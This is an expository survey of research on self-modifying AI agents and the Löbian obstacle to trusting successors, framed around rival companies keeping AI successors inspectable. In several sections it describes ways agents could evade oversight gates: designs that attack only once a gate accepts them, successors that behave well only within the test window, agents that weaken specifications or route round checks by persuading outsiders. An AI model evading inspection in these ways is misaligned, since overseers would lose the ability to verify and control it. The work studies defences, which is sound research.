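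Each generation also loses some mathematical ability. An agent builds a successor to get something more capable than itself, but here it can only approve one that can prove less. The hydra game is an example. A player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones, and eventually wins whatever the order of the cuts. If T is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, an agent with T+1 can prove this for all hydras at once, while an agent with T can only prove it for hydras of any given height.

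### When the goal is that every descendant is inspectable

Let G be the goal that all of the agent's descendants are inspectable. An agent is *good* if it is inspectable and builds only good successors. The parent needs a definition of "inspectable" that T can express. T can't prove that human engineers will understand a design, but it might prove that a particular checking program will give the right answer about the design within a million steps.

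The parent can use the child's design to show that the child is inspectable. It doesn't have to rely on anything the child will prove later, so it doesn't need the soundness schema.

The parent also has to show that the child will build only good successors. Suppose the child builds an agent Y only after proving in T that Y is good. The parent can conclude □Good(Y) for every grandchild Y from the child's design, but it can't derive Good(Y) from this without the soundness schema.

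The obstacle therefore comes up one generation later than it does for most goals. A parent that aims to win at chess has to trust the child's proofs about every move, but a parent that aims only to keep its descendants inspectable needs to trust just the child's proofs about new agents. So this second parent can approve an inspectable child that cannot build agents, whatever system the child reasons in, even one stronger than the parent's. In the chain above, the agent with T could build one more inspectable successor, as long as that successor cannot build agents.

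This affects the choice between designs L and O. Suppose an agent gets a bonus of 40 units for inspectable descendants, but counts it only when it has a proof that they will all be inspectable. If L reasons in T and can build successors, the agent can't prove this. It then values L at only 100 units and O at 130, so it builds O, although it would have built L if it had trusted L. A version of L that can't build anything would be worth 140 units, minus whatever the agent loses by having no further successors.

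An agent with the rule "build only inspectable agents that have this same rule" is in a better position, because whether the child contains the rule is a fact about the child's code. The parent can therefore obey the rule without proving anything about its grandchildren. It might never be able to prove that the whole line will stay inspectable, but the rule doesn't require that. An outsider who trusts T can add T's soundness as an assumption and conclude that every generation will be inspectable. Alternatively, every generation could run the same fixed check on its successor instead of trusting anyone's proofs.

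### A child that its parent can read

The parent first proves from the child's design that the child acts only on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model therefore assumes that the parent can read the child's design well enough to prove this. Rice's theorem doesn't make this assumption unreasonable, since the parent chooses the design.

But the assumption covers only the parent as a reader, so Design O could meet every condition in the model and still be opaque to the rival's engineers.

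Some designs from this literature would nevertheless suit an inspector well. Yudkowsky mentions separating a "suggester" from a "verifier". The suggester can use any method to find actions and proofs that they are safe, and the verifier checks each proof before the agent acts. The engineers could study only the verifier, which might be as short as the payment filter described earlier. They would learn that the agent never acts without a proof in T that the action serves G. If they accept T, they can conclude that its actions do serve G. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the engineers don't have to derive T's soundness from T itself.

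This answers the rival's question only if G covers the rival's systems. Otherwise, the suggester might find a proof that attacking them serves G, and the verifier would approve the attack.

### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify building the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. One idea is to use a sequence of systems in which T₀ has an axiom that T₁ is sound, T₁ has an axiom that T₂ is sound, and so on. This seems to avoid the Löbian obstacle because no system has an axiom about its own soundness.

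It fails because raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and T₀ can prove this. T₀ therefore proves that T₁ proves whatever T₀ proves. T₀ also has the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true. It can therefore derive its own soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem it then proves everything.

Their first construction fixes this by attaching a condition to each axiom. The axiom in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is sound applies only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for set theory. A computer can check this for any particular n, so each agent can trust the next one. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every n, since that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. So T₀ can't raise all the indices at once, and the contradiction doesn't arise.

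The drawback is that an agent that reasons in T₀ believes that ZF contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician would accept. In T₀, assuming that the condition holds for every n leads to a contradiction, so T₀ proves that the condition fails for some n. This belief is a poor basis for an agent that is supposed to answer an inspector's questions correctly.

The second construction, called parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system. It adds a symbol k, which stands for a whole number the agent cannot find out, and an axiom that if k is greater than 0 and the system proves φ, then φ is true with k−1 in place of k. When a child proves that an action is safe for the next k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for the next k−1. If the goal is inspectability, the parent would conclude that its descendants will stay inspectable for k−1 generations.

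The axiom is consistent with any value of k, because it has no effect when k is 0, and if it holds for k = n, it also holds for k = n+1. People outside the system can therefore take k to be as large as they like. The agent can't do this, and it isn't clear what k would mean to it or why it should believe the axiom. In their abstract, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe these methods as technical and the underlying puzzles as only partially addressed.

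Weaver's reply, from December 2013, adds the notion of assertibility to the formal system. A statement is *assertible* if it has a perfect rational justification. In his system, one can always infer "A is assertible" from A, but no general rule allows the reverse inference. The system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, and this leads to no contradiction as long as its basic arithmetic axioms are true. In exchange, Weaver gives up the assumption that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

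He then changes the criterion for acting so that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine with the theorem-proving assistant can now act on the assistant's report without checking the proof.

Weaver points out that letting a successor act is harder, because the old agent has to approve all of the successor's judgements in advance. One of his suggestions is to let the successor only prove theorems, while the old agent does all the acting. This could suit the rivals, since the engineers already understand the old agent, which would stay in charge. But an agent includes everything it relies on to make decisions. If the old agent accepts the successor's reports of proofs without checking them, the engineers also have to be able to establish that the successor never reports a proof it hasn't found. If the old agent checks every proof itself, the engineers can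 ignore the successor, but the old agent has to check line by line again.

Weaver offers his own endless chain for successors that do act. It uses numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each exactly one larger than the next. The first agent acts only if it can prove that the action makes it assertible that it is assertible (and so on, for κ₁ layers) that the agent will reach its goal. The second agent needs only κ₂ layers, one fewer, which is just enough of a difference for the first agent to approve it. The numbers can't be ordinary whole numbers, because those can't decrease forever. The system is still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of these numbers. Weaver calls it "admittedly nonstandard" and thinks that the problem, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff pose it, probably has no standard solution.

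### Asking a successor for less

Another way round the obstacle is to require less than a proof that a successor is good. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (cousin_it, 2017), a forum post, explores this with a toy problem. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y, whose code X can read, as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. X can also ask an oracle whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves any given statement. For our purposes, saying yes to chocolate can stand for being open to outside inspection.

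Some simple programs win but aren't much use. A program that refuses all successors wins, and so does one that accepts only exact copies of itself, but neither can ever improve. A program that accepts any Y that PA proves is a winner can improve, but the Löbian obstacle keeps it from accepting itself.

Having X accept Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" would not fix the problem, because X would then accept every loser. Suppose Y is a loser. If X accepts Y, then X is a loser too, so the quoted statement is trivially true because X isn't a winner. PA can prove this, which means it proves that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement itself, so X accepts Y.

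The version of X that works accepts a successor Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no successor that X accepts can lose in one step. So X can't lose in two steps, which means its successors can't lose in two steps, and so on. X also accepts itself, because it obviously can't lose in fewer steps than itself.

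A correspondent named Wei suggested another condition, that PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. Applied to inspection, this would prevent any generation from approving a design that an earlier generation would have rejected. This would reassure a rival, but if later agents learned of better ways to be inspectable, they could not use designs that the first agent would have rejected.

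In both versions, X never proves that its successor is a winner. The "fewer steps" condition establishes only that the successor is no closer to losing than X is. An outside observer who assumes that PA is sound proves that the whole chain wins. A rival's engineers could do this, provided they can confirm that the program they are inspecting applies the condition.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) keeps the chocolate problem but changes the definition of a good program. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good. Payor's program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor is good. To accept itself, it has to prove that every successor it accepts is provably good. The proof is trivial because this is exactly its test for accepting a successor. Payor notes that the idea is at least 13 years old.

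The parent now shows that whenever a new successor comes along, there will be a proof at that time that the successor is good, instead of trying to show in advance that all later proofs will be right. This fits the rivals' agreement quite well, because each successor could arrive with a proof, and the engineers could run it through their own checker before the handover if it is short enough for the checker to handle.

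Payor calls the solution brittle. His program rejects an otherwise identical bot that looks for a proof that there is a proof that its successor is good. To accept this bot, the program would have to infer "T proves it" from "T proves that T proves it", which again requires trust in T. An agent built this way would turn down reasonable successors that justify themselves slightly differently.

### Agents that don't rely on proof

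*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that Löb's theorem also causes problems in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, where agents have beliefs instead of proofs. The theorem follows if an agent can think about self-referential sentences, believes whatever its logic proves, believes the consequences of its beliefs, and believes that it has each of those beliefs. If the agent must also never believe a contradiction, the logic becomes inconsistent.

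Ahrenbach drops the assumption that an agent that knows something always knows that it knows it, and the matching assumption for belief. In his preferred logic, an agent that believes something need only consider it possible that it knows it. Löb's theorem then no longer follows.

An agent that acts on proofs in T can't avoid the problem this way. When T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable in T, because a machine can check the proof. Ahrenbach's logics describe a different kind of agent, which deals with the outside world on incomplete evidence, and he doesn't apply them to an agent that builds successors.

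One reader of Payor's post suggested requiring only a high probability that each successor will accept the chocolate. If the chance of failure is at most 0.5% in the first handover and halves with each one after that, the total chance of failure stays below 1%, however many generations there are. Reliability would have to keep improving at that rate, though, and Payor replied that an agent also needs some reason to trust the probabilities.

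Yudkowsky had already pointed out why the 2013 methods don't carry over easily to probabilities. A parent can rely on a proof that its child will find later, because a proof stays valid whatever else the agent learns, but a probability can change with new evidence. A child might be 99% sure that a design is inspectable, then notice something that lowers this to 10%. A verifier that had checked only the original reasoning would have approved a bad successor.

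Most later work has nevertheless moved to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and their solutions look much less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, and that these properties tile, than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to help explain how separate agents can come to cooperate, which the two rivals need their AIs to do.

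## Schemes in which every successor must pass a check

An agent that can't trust its successor's proofs can still require every proposed successor to pass a check, called a *gate*, before anyone builds it or switches it on. Whether a gate keeps successors inspectable depends on what it checks. The gate in the best-known design for a self-modifying machine checks only whether a change is useful.

### The Gödel machine

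Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for improvements. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the original software, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. It tries out new programs together with possible proofs until it has proved that, at some time t in the near future,

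u(switch to the new program at t) > u(keep running the old one)

The machine then hands control to the new program, which can rewrite everything in memory except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. It can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later, because a machine that keeps running its old program also keeps searching. A rewrite therefore fails the test if it would interfere with a much better one later. Schmidhuber concludes that, as long as the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal by its present utility function. The proof is demanding because it also has to account for all the later rewrites that a change makes possible. The Löbian obstacle adds a further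 difficulty if the machine has to rely on proofs that the new program hasn't found yet.

The test protects the utility function. Schmidhuber responds to the worry that the machine might switch to a bogus function with enormous rewards by noting that it would first have to prove the switch useful under its current function.

Nothing else in the machine has this protection. If the environment rewards the machine for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete its own proof searcher to save time. Schmidhuber expects more modest changes in most cases, such as speeding up parts of the proof searcher. He thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile. The proof need not be harder if no engineer can understand the faster subroutine.

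A Gödel machine therefore keeps its program readable only if its utility function gives it a reason to. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the expected sum of future rewards from outside the machine, so a readable program has no advantage over an unreadable one that earns the same. The machine would replace its readable program with an unreadable one as soon as it could prove that the switch would increase utility. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that makes any change it can prove does no harm. That version might switch to an unreadable program even without any gain in utility.

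Designers can prevent this, because Schmidhuber's general definition lets utility depend on everything in the machine's memory, including its program. (Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents excluded such utility functions.) If designers add the 40-unit bonus for an agent that keeps itself and everything it builds inspectable, a machine with true axioms can never prove that O is better than L, or that it should delete the bonus.

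Proofs of this kind are hard to find for systems that learn from noisy data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires statistical evidence that a change improves performance on a stated objective, and limits the risk of error over the whole series of changes. These guarantees are weaker than a proof. Readability would again have to be part of the objective for the check to protect it.

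### A gate that never changes

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, reports the observation that anyone who actually builds a Gödel machine must choose between an endless series of evaluators, each judging the one before, and one they simply declare fixed. A fixed evaluator can be very simple, which would make it easier to inspect.

Let C be a program that reads the full text of a proposed design and accepts it only if

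- the design is in a readable format that the rivals have agreed on, and
- the design contains an exact copy of C, and the format gives it no way to start or change a program except through that copy.

C can check for the copy by comparing it, symbol by symbol, with its own text. Every agent in the line then passes C, by induction:

1. The engineers run C on the original agent, and it passes.
2. Suppose the agent in generation n passes. It contains C and can start a new program only if C accepts it. So whatever it builds as generation n+1 passes too.
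3. So the agent in every generation passes.

No one ever concludes that a statement is true because a successor has proved it, so the argument doesn't need the soundness schema. Each generation runs C on the next one's design, and the engineers can repeat the run on their own computer. Later agents don't have to reason in weaker systems. They can know more than their predecessors, plan better and use stronger mathematics, because C doesn't test for any of this.

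The argument assumes that the hardware runs C correctly and that the agent can't bypass it. An agent that can send email might persuade a stranger to build O, and C would never check the design. Having a gate doesn't determine whether a system built that way counts as something the agent built.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a software project that works in a similar way. Every new capability has to pass automated tests that the developers fixed in advance. A core set of safety rules stayed the same through six releases, the last of which let the system modify itself, subject to the same kind of tests. Six releases is a short chain compared with the endless one in the induction, but it shows that a system can gain capabilities while the check on its core stays the same.

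The drawback of a fixed gate is that no agent in the line can improve it. C rejects a design that contains a better version of C, because the copy isn't exact. If researchers invent a format that engineers can read twice as fast, no descendant can use it. If the gate also requires agents to prove in T that their actions are safe, no descendant can switch to a stronger system for those proofs. A bug in C would be worse, since every generation inherits it and later generations are better at finding designs that exploit it.

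Under Wei's condition from the chocolate problem, C could accept a stricter replacement, but never one that allows a new format. Alternatively, C could accept any gate that both companies have signed. The gate could then improve as fast as the engineers can evaluate proposals, though an agent that wants to build O would have a reason to persuade the engineers to sign a worse one. Signed gates still seem better for the rivals, because their agreement already depends on the engineers' judgement and a permanent bug could ruin the agreement.

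### Properties of text and properties of behaviour

C checks only a program's text, whereas Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that the theorem doesn't apply to questions such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a computer can answer by counting. He argues that this is little help with safety, because safety is about what a system does, not its source code.

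Inspectability depends on both how a program behaves and how it is written. Two programs can give the same output for every input even though engineers can follow only one of them. But a readable format is of little use if the readable part doesn't determine what the agent does.

Suppose a design consists of a clear planner and a large file labelled as a spelling dictionary. C can confirm that the planner is readable, but the file might contain a program that runs in the background and takes control from the planner if a certain calculation ever finishes. To find out whether that will happen, C would have to work out whether the calculation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

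C can deal with the dictionary by being strict. The format could forbid designs from running data as instructions, so the text alone would be enough to show that a dictionary never takes control. It could also require every outgoing action to pass through a short filter, like the one for payments. C would then reject some harmless designs, including ones whose background program never does anything. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which rules out only a gate that gets every case right.

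Gumbau Mezquita goes further and argues that no algorithm can tell, from the fact that a system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. On his account, lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped developing. The fixed gate doesn't contradict his theorem, because the theorem is about behaviour and covers every change a computer could carry out, while the gate guarantees a property of the text and allows only the changes that C accepts. He lists limits on the permitted changes among the sacrifices that can make certification possible. The size of this sacrifice depends on how many good designs C rejects.

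He also points out that a computer could in principle check all the behaviour of a single finite system, but the check may take far too long. An inspector who has to finish before the handover is then no better off than if the question were undecidable.

### A design that is good only if the gate rejects it

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate, however clever, can in general avoid rejecting good designs. In their model, a gate V compares the current program p with a proposed replacement q and always returns a verdict. Each program has a true score J, which may be impossible to compute. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only replacements that score higher than p, and *complete* if it accepts all such replacements.

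Their Theorem 1 proves that no gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 if a program outputs 1 when its input is 0, and let J be 0 otherwise. Take any gate V, and a current program p that outputs 0 and so has a score of 0. Now let q be a program that does the following when its input is 0:

- run V on p and q;
- if V accepts q, output 0;
- if V rejects q, output 1.

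Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to their own text, guarantees that such a q exists. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so V isn't sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V isn't complete.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help, because a computer could turn such a gate, if it errs at most a third of the time, into one that never errs. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

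The proof needs a gate that always finishes, two programs with different scores, and a score that depends only on behaviour. The rivals' scheme meets the first two conditions, since their gate has to finish to give a verdict before the handover, and some designs are inspectable while others aren't. It doesn't meet the third, because whether a design is in a readable format doesn't depend on its behaviour. A program like q can react to the verdict by behaving differently, but it can't change the text the gate has already read. So the theorem doesn't rule out a gate that is both sound and complete about format.

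The proof does apply to the claim that the readable part drives the agent. Take a readable plan R, and give a design a score of 1 if it behaves exactly as R describes and 0 if it doesn't. This score depends only on behaviour, as the proof requires. The counterexample is a design that contains both R and another plan, and follows R if the gate rejects it and the other plan if the gate accepts it. The same construction works for the question in the rivals' agreement, using a design that is peaceful if rejected and attacks if accepted.

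Such a design runs the gate on itself and then acts on the verdict. Moser and colleagues say their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

For the rivals, soundness matters much more than completeness. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a useful gate can also be sound if it rejects the cases it can't settle, so the theorem doesn't rule out a line of agents that stays inspectable. It shows that a gate that reliably protects the part of inspectability that depends on behaviour will sometimes block a successor that would have been fine, and the agent then loses whatever that successor was worth.

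### What a time limit fixes, and what it misses

Moser and colleagues recover both guarantees by limiting what the gate has to check. Their Theorem 3 counts only what a program does in its first T steps, and limits the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate can run every proposal for T steps and pick one that scores higher than the current program. The self-referential trick no longer works, because a proposal would have to run the whole gate within its own T steps, and the gate takes longer than that.

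Inspectors always have limited time, so this is closer to the rivals' situation. But the guarantee covers only the first T steps. If the engineers can simulate only the first month, a successor that behaves well that month and attacks in the next gets a perfect score.

Repeated updates cause a further problem, which doesn't need a deceptive design. Proposition 2 in the same paper describes a series of programs that a time-limited gate accepts one after another while they get steadily worse. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the gate counts how many a program solves within the time limit:

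| Program | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly to count | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the measured score by one and lowers the true score by one. The gate doesn't detect the loss because the slow solutions never counted toward the measured score.

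Something similar could happen to inspection. Suppose the tasks are ten questions about the agent, and the gate counts how many an inspecting program can answer within an hour. Given a week, engineers could answer all ten about the original agent. Five updates later, the program can answer five in minutes, but nobody can ever answer the other five. This is an analogy, because the proposition is about what programs output, not how well people can inspect them, but the counting is the same if such designs exist. An agent that gains something from each update could end up here without intending to.

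Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would reveal the missing slow solutions. They leave open how fast the true score can fall if the agent adapts its proposals to the schedule. The rivals could also hold every generation to the same standard instead of accepting any improvement on the previous one. If the inspecting program must answer all ten questions correctly within the hour, the number of answerable questions can't fall below ten. The original agent in this example would fail that test, so the rivals would have to start with a different design.

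### Opaque successors that come with a proof

If the rival only wants to know whether the successor will attack, the agent could build O and supply a proof that it won't. This applies proof-carrying code, which dates back to work by Necula in 1997. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) explains that an untrusted producer of code has to supply a proof that the code meets the recipient's safety policy. A rival that can check the proof can confirm that O won't attack, so O would count as inspectable on that question even though nobody understands how it works.

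This changes which design the agent would choose. With the rival's cooperation, O plus a proof brings 130 + 50 = 180 units and L brings 150. The agent would build O as long as producing the proof used fewer than 30 units.

A gate that accepts only designs with valid proofs is sound if its proof system is sound, and it suits a long series of updates much better than a gate that estimates safety. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares the two in a model where safe and unsafe updates can look alike. He calculates that over a million proposals, with an expected total of one false acceptance, an estimating gate would accept the equivalent of about 87 good updates, while a proof-based gate would accept about 500,000 if it could prove half of the good proposals safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, his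 proof-based gate accepted about 35% of the safe updates, and its guarantee depended on an estimated bound.

O might also be perfectly safe and still have no proof that anyone can find. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that checks proofs in a fixed system must miss infinitely many real improvements, because for their simple score, a computer with enough time could list every improvement that has a proof, but no computer could list every real one. If a proof exists but is too long for the inspector to check, a short cryptographic certificate might help. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes certificates that a verifier can check without repeating the whole computation or seeing all the private data. These would also suit a company that wants to keep its design secret.

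Another approach is to require a proof for each action instead of for the whole agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) run the agent inside a sandbox called the Airlock. The agent can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools, and each time it uses one it must supply a proof that the action respects a formal contract. The Airlock checks each proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

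In their example, a travel agency's AI arranges a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the AI to send the family's passport only to the consulate. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. Nobody has rated the hotel yet, so the AI can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the Airlock blocks it regardless of why the AI chose that hotel. The hotel then gets a rating of 5, and the booking stays blocked.

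Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, including a malicious one, under assumptions that don't involve the agent. The rival could therefore let the other company replace L with O without a new inspection, as long as O acts only through the Airlock. But their construction covers one agent under one contract. An AI that runs much of a company, talks to thousands of people and designs new machines would need a far larger contract and a good model of everything its tools can do.

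An inspector who relies on a proof must also trust several other things. For the Airlock, Ciliberto and colleagues list a small proof checker, the Airlock's open software and the tools' descriptions of the world. The proof checker and the software are the easiest to inspect, because the rival's engineers can study them once and use them for every successor. The descriptions are harder to inspect, and if a tool can do something that its description leaves out, a harmful action may pass with a valid proof.

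The inspector also has to trust that the proof establishes the right thing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) considers a project in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and any of them may try to cheat. An agent might weaken the specification, which defines what the program must do, until it is trivial to satisfy. It might also slip in an unproved assumption or exploit a bug in the checker. A human must therefore review a specification before it is trusted, and the system then blocks the agents from changing it. The analysis does not cover attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the machine that builds the software, all of which would worry a rival.

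For the two companies, the specification would have to define what counts as an attack. Breaking into the rival's servers is an obvious case, but the definition might not cover persuading one of the rival's employees to hand over a password, or buying the only supplier of a part the rival needs. A proof about O does not rule out harms the specification omits. Engineers who can follow L's planning might notice it preparing something nobody had thought to forbid.

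## Stability theorems for expected-utility agents, and why inspection falls outside them

A gate stops an agent from building a successor it might otherwise want to build. Demski and colleagues ask instead when an agent would not want to change itself. Their agents compare expected utilities without needing proofs, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. But their theorems rely on an assumption about the agent's surroundings that can fail once somebody looks inside the agent and acts on what they find.

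### How probabilities get round Löb's theorem

Löb's argument relies on the fact that whenever a formal system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the equivalent would be that whenever it gives a statement a probability of at least 90%, it is certain that it does so.

An agent that can think about its own probabilities can't always know them this precisely. Take the sentence S, "This agent gives S a probability below 30%." If the agent gave S exactly 30% and knew it, it would know that S was false and should have given it 0%. If it gave S 29% and knew it, it would know that S was true and should have given it 100%. The agent can avoid the contradiction by being unsure of its own probabilities by some margin, which can be as small as you like but not zero. It then gives S about 30% and can't tell whether the exact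 figure is below 30%.

That margin blocks Löb's argument, which would use the sentence L, defined as "if the agent gives L a probability of at least 90%, then φ". Suppose the agent gives L exactly 90%. To derive φ from L, it would have to be certain that its probability for L is at least 90%, but it can only be certain that it is above, say, 89.9%.

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem also has a direct counterexample. Let φ be "0 = 1". The agent is certain that φ is false, and it knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, so it knows that it gives φ less than 90%. It can therefore establish "if I give φ at least 90%, then φ is true", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent would have to believe that 0 = 1, and it doesn't.

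An agent of this kind can trust, to within a tiny margin, a successor that reasons as it does, without ending up believing everything. Armstrong observed this in 2013 but, as Demski and colleagues point out, didn't prove that any particular agent tiles. They also warn that the best-known framework for such self-referential probabilities, by Paul Christiano and others, would require too much computation for a real machine.

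### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust between two moments at which an agent makes a decision. The agent at one moment trusts its version at another if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier moments trusts its later versions with respect to changes that could remove those properties.

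They doubt that a desirable property will usually tile on its own. Any argument that it tiles relies on other properties of the agent, and those have to tile too. For example, if an agent stays inspectable because it wants the rival's cooperation, its successors also have to want that cooperation and be able to predict what would end it.

The definition also works between separate agents, including a person and an AI. By this standard, the rival's engineers trust an AI if they don't want to change it. That might be only because they have overlooked something, so their trust is justified only if they have some other way to find out what the AI will do.

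The theorems concern agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it should have little need to modify itself to restrict its later choices.

### Fairness and the first theorem

In the model, a policy lists an action for every observation the agent might make, including its memories as part of the observation. Some actions change this list. For example, a robot might solder its own circuits today so that it will refuse a request for data tomorrow. Demski and colleagues pair every such action with an imitation that looks identical from the outside but leaves the list unchanged. In the robot's case, the imitation is pretending to solder.

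To find an agent's *effective behaviour*, one replaces each self-modification with its imitation and writes the change it would have made directly into the policy. The robot that solders today and therefore refuses tomorrow becomes one that pretends to solder today and still refuses tomorrow. If the new policy contains further self-modifications, one repeats the procedure until none remain. Demski and colleagues assume that this always leads to a single result, which rules out both endless loops of self-modification and self-modifications that might fail.

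Write eff(π) for the effective behaviour of a policy π, and E[u | π] for the utility the agent expects if it follows π. The *fairness assumption* is then:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E[u | π₁] = E[u | π₂].

Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some assumption like "an agent's results depend on what it does, not on how it thinks", since otherwise the environment could punish agents for tiling. It would be fair to punish agents for walking east, because they could walk in another direction, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ rather than Python.

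Their Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, the version of the theory that chooses a whole policy at once. It states that under the fairness assumption, such an agent does not strictly prefer any policy that involves self-modification. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let π be any policy with self-modifications. Then eff(π) is a policy without any.
2. There is nothing left to replace in eff(π), so its effective behaviour is just eff(π) again. The two policies therefore have the same effective behaviour.
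3. By the fairness assumption, they have the same expected utility. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is one that doesn't and is just as good.

Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent decides everything it will ever do in one enormous calculation. It therefore never has to trust a later self whose actions it can't predict, which is what the Vingean principle requires an agent to do.

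### An agent that chooses one action at a time

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect, because the agent works out its response to each observation separately. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory of the first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it probably presses red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too, and end up with $5.

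An agent with this weakness has a reason to modify itself into one that follows UDT 1.1. Theorem 2 avoids the problem by assuming that the agent never judges its own choices in a way that could trap it like this. Demski and colleagues call that assumption bold and unjustifiable, since the agent then trusts itself only because it believes its decisions are good.

In Theorem 3, the agent reasons about how it makes decisions. Suppose it could modify itself today so that it takes a certain action tomorrow. The argument is roughly as follows:

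1. By a version of the fairness assumption for single actions, the modification is worth exactly as much as its imitation today together with that action tomorrow.
2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and any action tomorrow.
3. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 tomorrow, and it expects this to do as well as tomorrow's part of the best combination.
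4. So some ordinary action today is at least as good as the modification.

Under the Vingean principle, the agent has to know which rule will select its action tomorrow, but not which action that will be.

Demski and colleagues consider two of the premises too strong. One is that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only a single observation and can never force another self-modification. They expect future work can relax this considerably, though not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

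The other premise, in step 3, is that the agent knows how good tomorrow's choice will be, or at least does not underestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and acknowledges that the premise comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace this premise with something based on logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The only requirement is that bettors with limited computing power cannot exploit its mistakes. Its early probabilities can therefore be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for UDT because UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some extra conditions would lead to a more realistic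 theorem, but they have not proved it.

Theorem 3 doesn't apply to most handovers because it covers only limited self-modification. Replacing design L with design O would change how the agent responds in a vast number of situations at once. Theorem 1 allows changes this large, but both theorems rely on fairness, which Demski and colleagues don't list among the theorems' weaknesses.

### One policy, two programs

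Suppose two programs respond to every observation in the same way, but engineers can read only one of them. In the model, they are the same agent, because a policy lists only what the agent does. An action that replaced the readable program with the unreadable one would leave the policy the same, so it would not count as a change in the model.

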